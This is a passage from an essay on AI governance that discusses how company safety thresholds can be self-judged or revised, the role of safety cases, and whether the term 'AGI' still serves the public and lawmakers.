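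Thresholds have their own weaknesses. The companies that set them also judge whether their models have reached them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the company's policy for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Companies can also change their rules as a model approaches a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, after Astra had come near the Critical level. The revision might make the rules stricter, but outsiders have limited ability to ensure that.

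The weakness of thresholds most relevant to definitions is that they cover only dangers somebody has thought of. Byrnes's and Herd's accounts are still useful here, because the more a system can learn by itself, the less anyone can infer from a list of dangerous skills it lacked last month. Anthropic's research threshold covers part of this problem, because the company chose AI research partly on the grounds that automating it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. OpenAI has moved towards a different remedy. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable, like the safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. Such an argument has to cover the whole system,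 including abilities that no threshold mentions.

### Whether the public still needs the word

Few voters or legislators will study one company's four thresholds and another's different set. They may already know the word "AGI", which conveys that the companies are trying to build something much more powerful than a better search engine. Replacing it would be difficult. Herd observes that people use "transformative AI" relatively little, though its supporters introduced it partly to avoid arguments about abilities. He also warns that fighting over definitions tends to polarize people, and that hostility towards safety advocates could do more harm than an unclear term.

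Toner agrees that vagueness is sometimes harmless. People call someone "AGI-pilled" if he thinks AI will soon be a very big deal, and the term works without an exact threshold for AGI. Similarly, "cancer" covers many diseases. The word is useful for raising money and persuading people to see a doctor, but doctors need a more specific diagnosis to choose a treatment.

The public can also understand more specific ideas if someone describes them vividly. Cotra complains that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" lose people's attention. Anyone can understand the question of whether the machines would carry on if everyone died, and it is much harder to misread than "AGI".

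Vagueness weakens rules and promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, so the wording of a threshold can affect what the law requires. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns that the choice of terms can determine whether a law is enforceable. A promise to add safeguards "before AGI" would commit a company to very little, because the company could always decide that AGI had not arrived.
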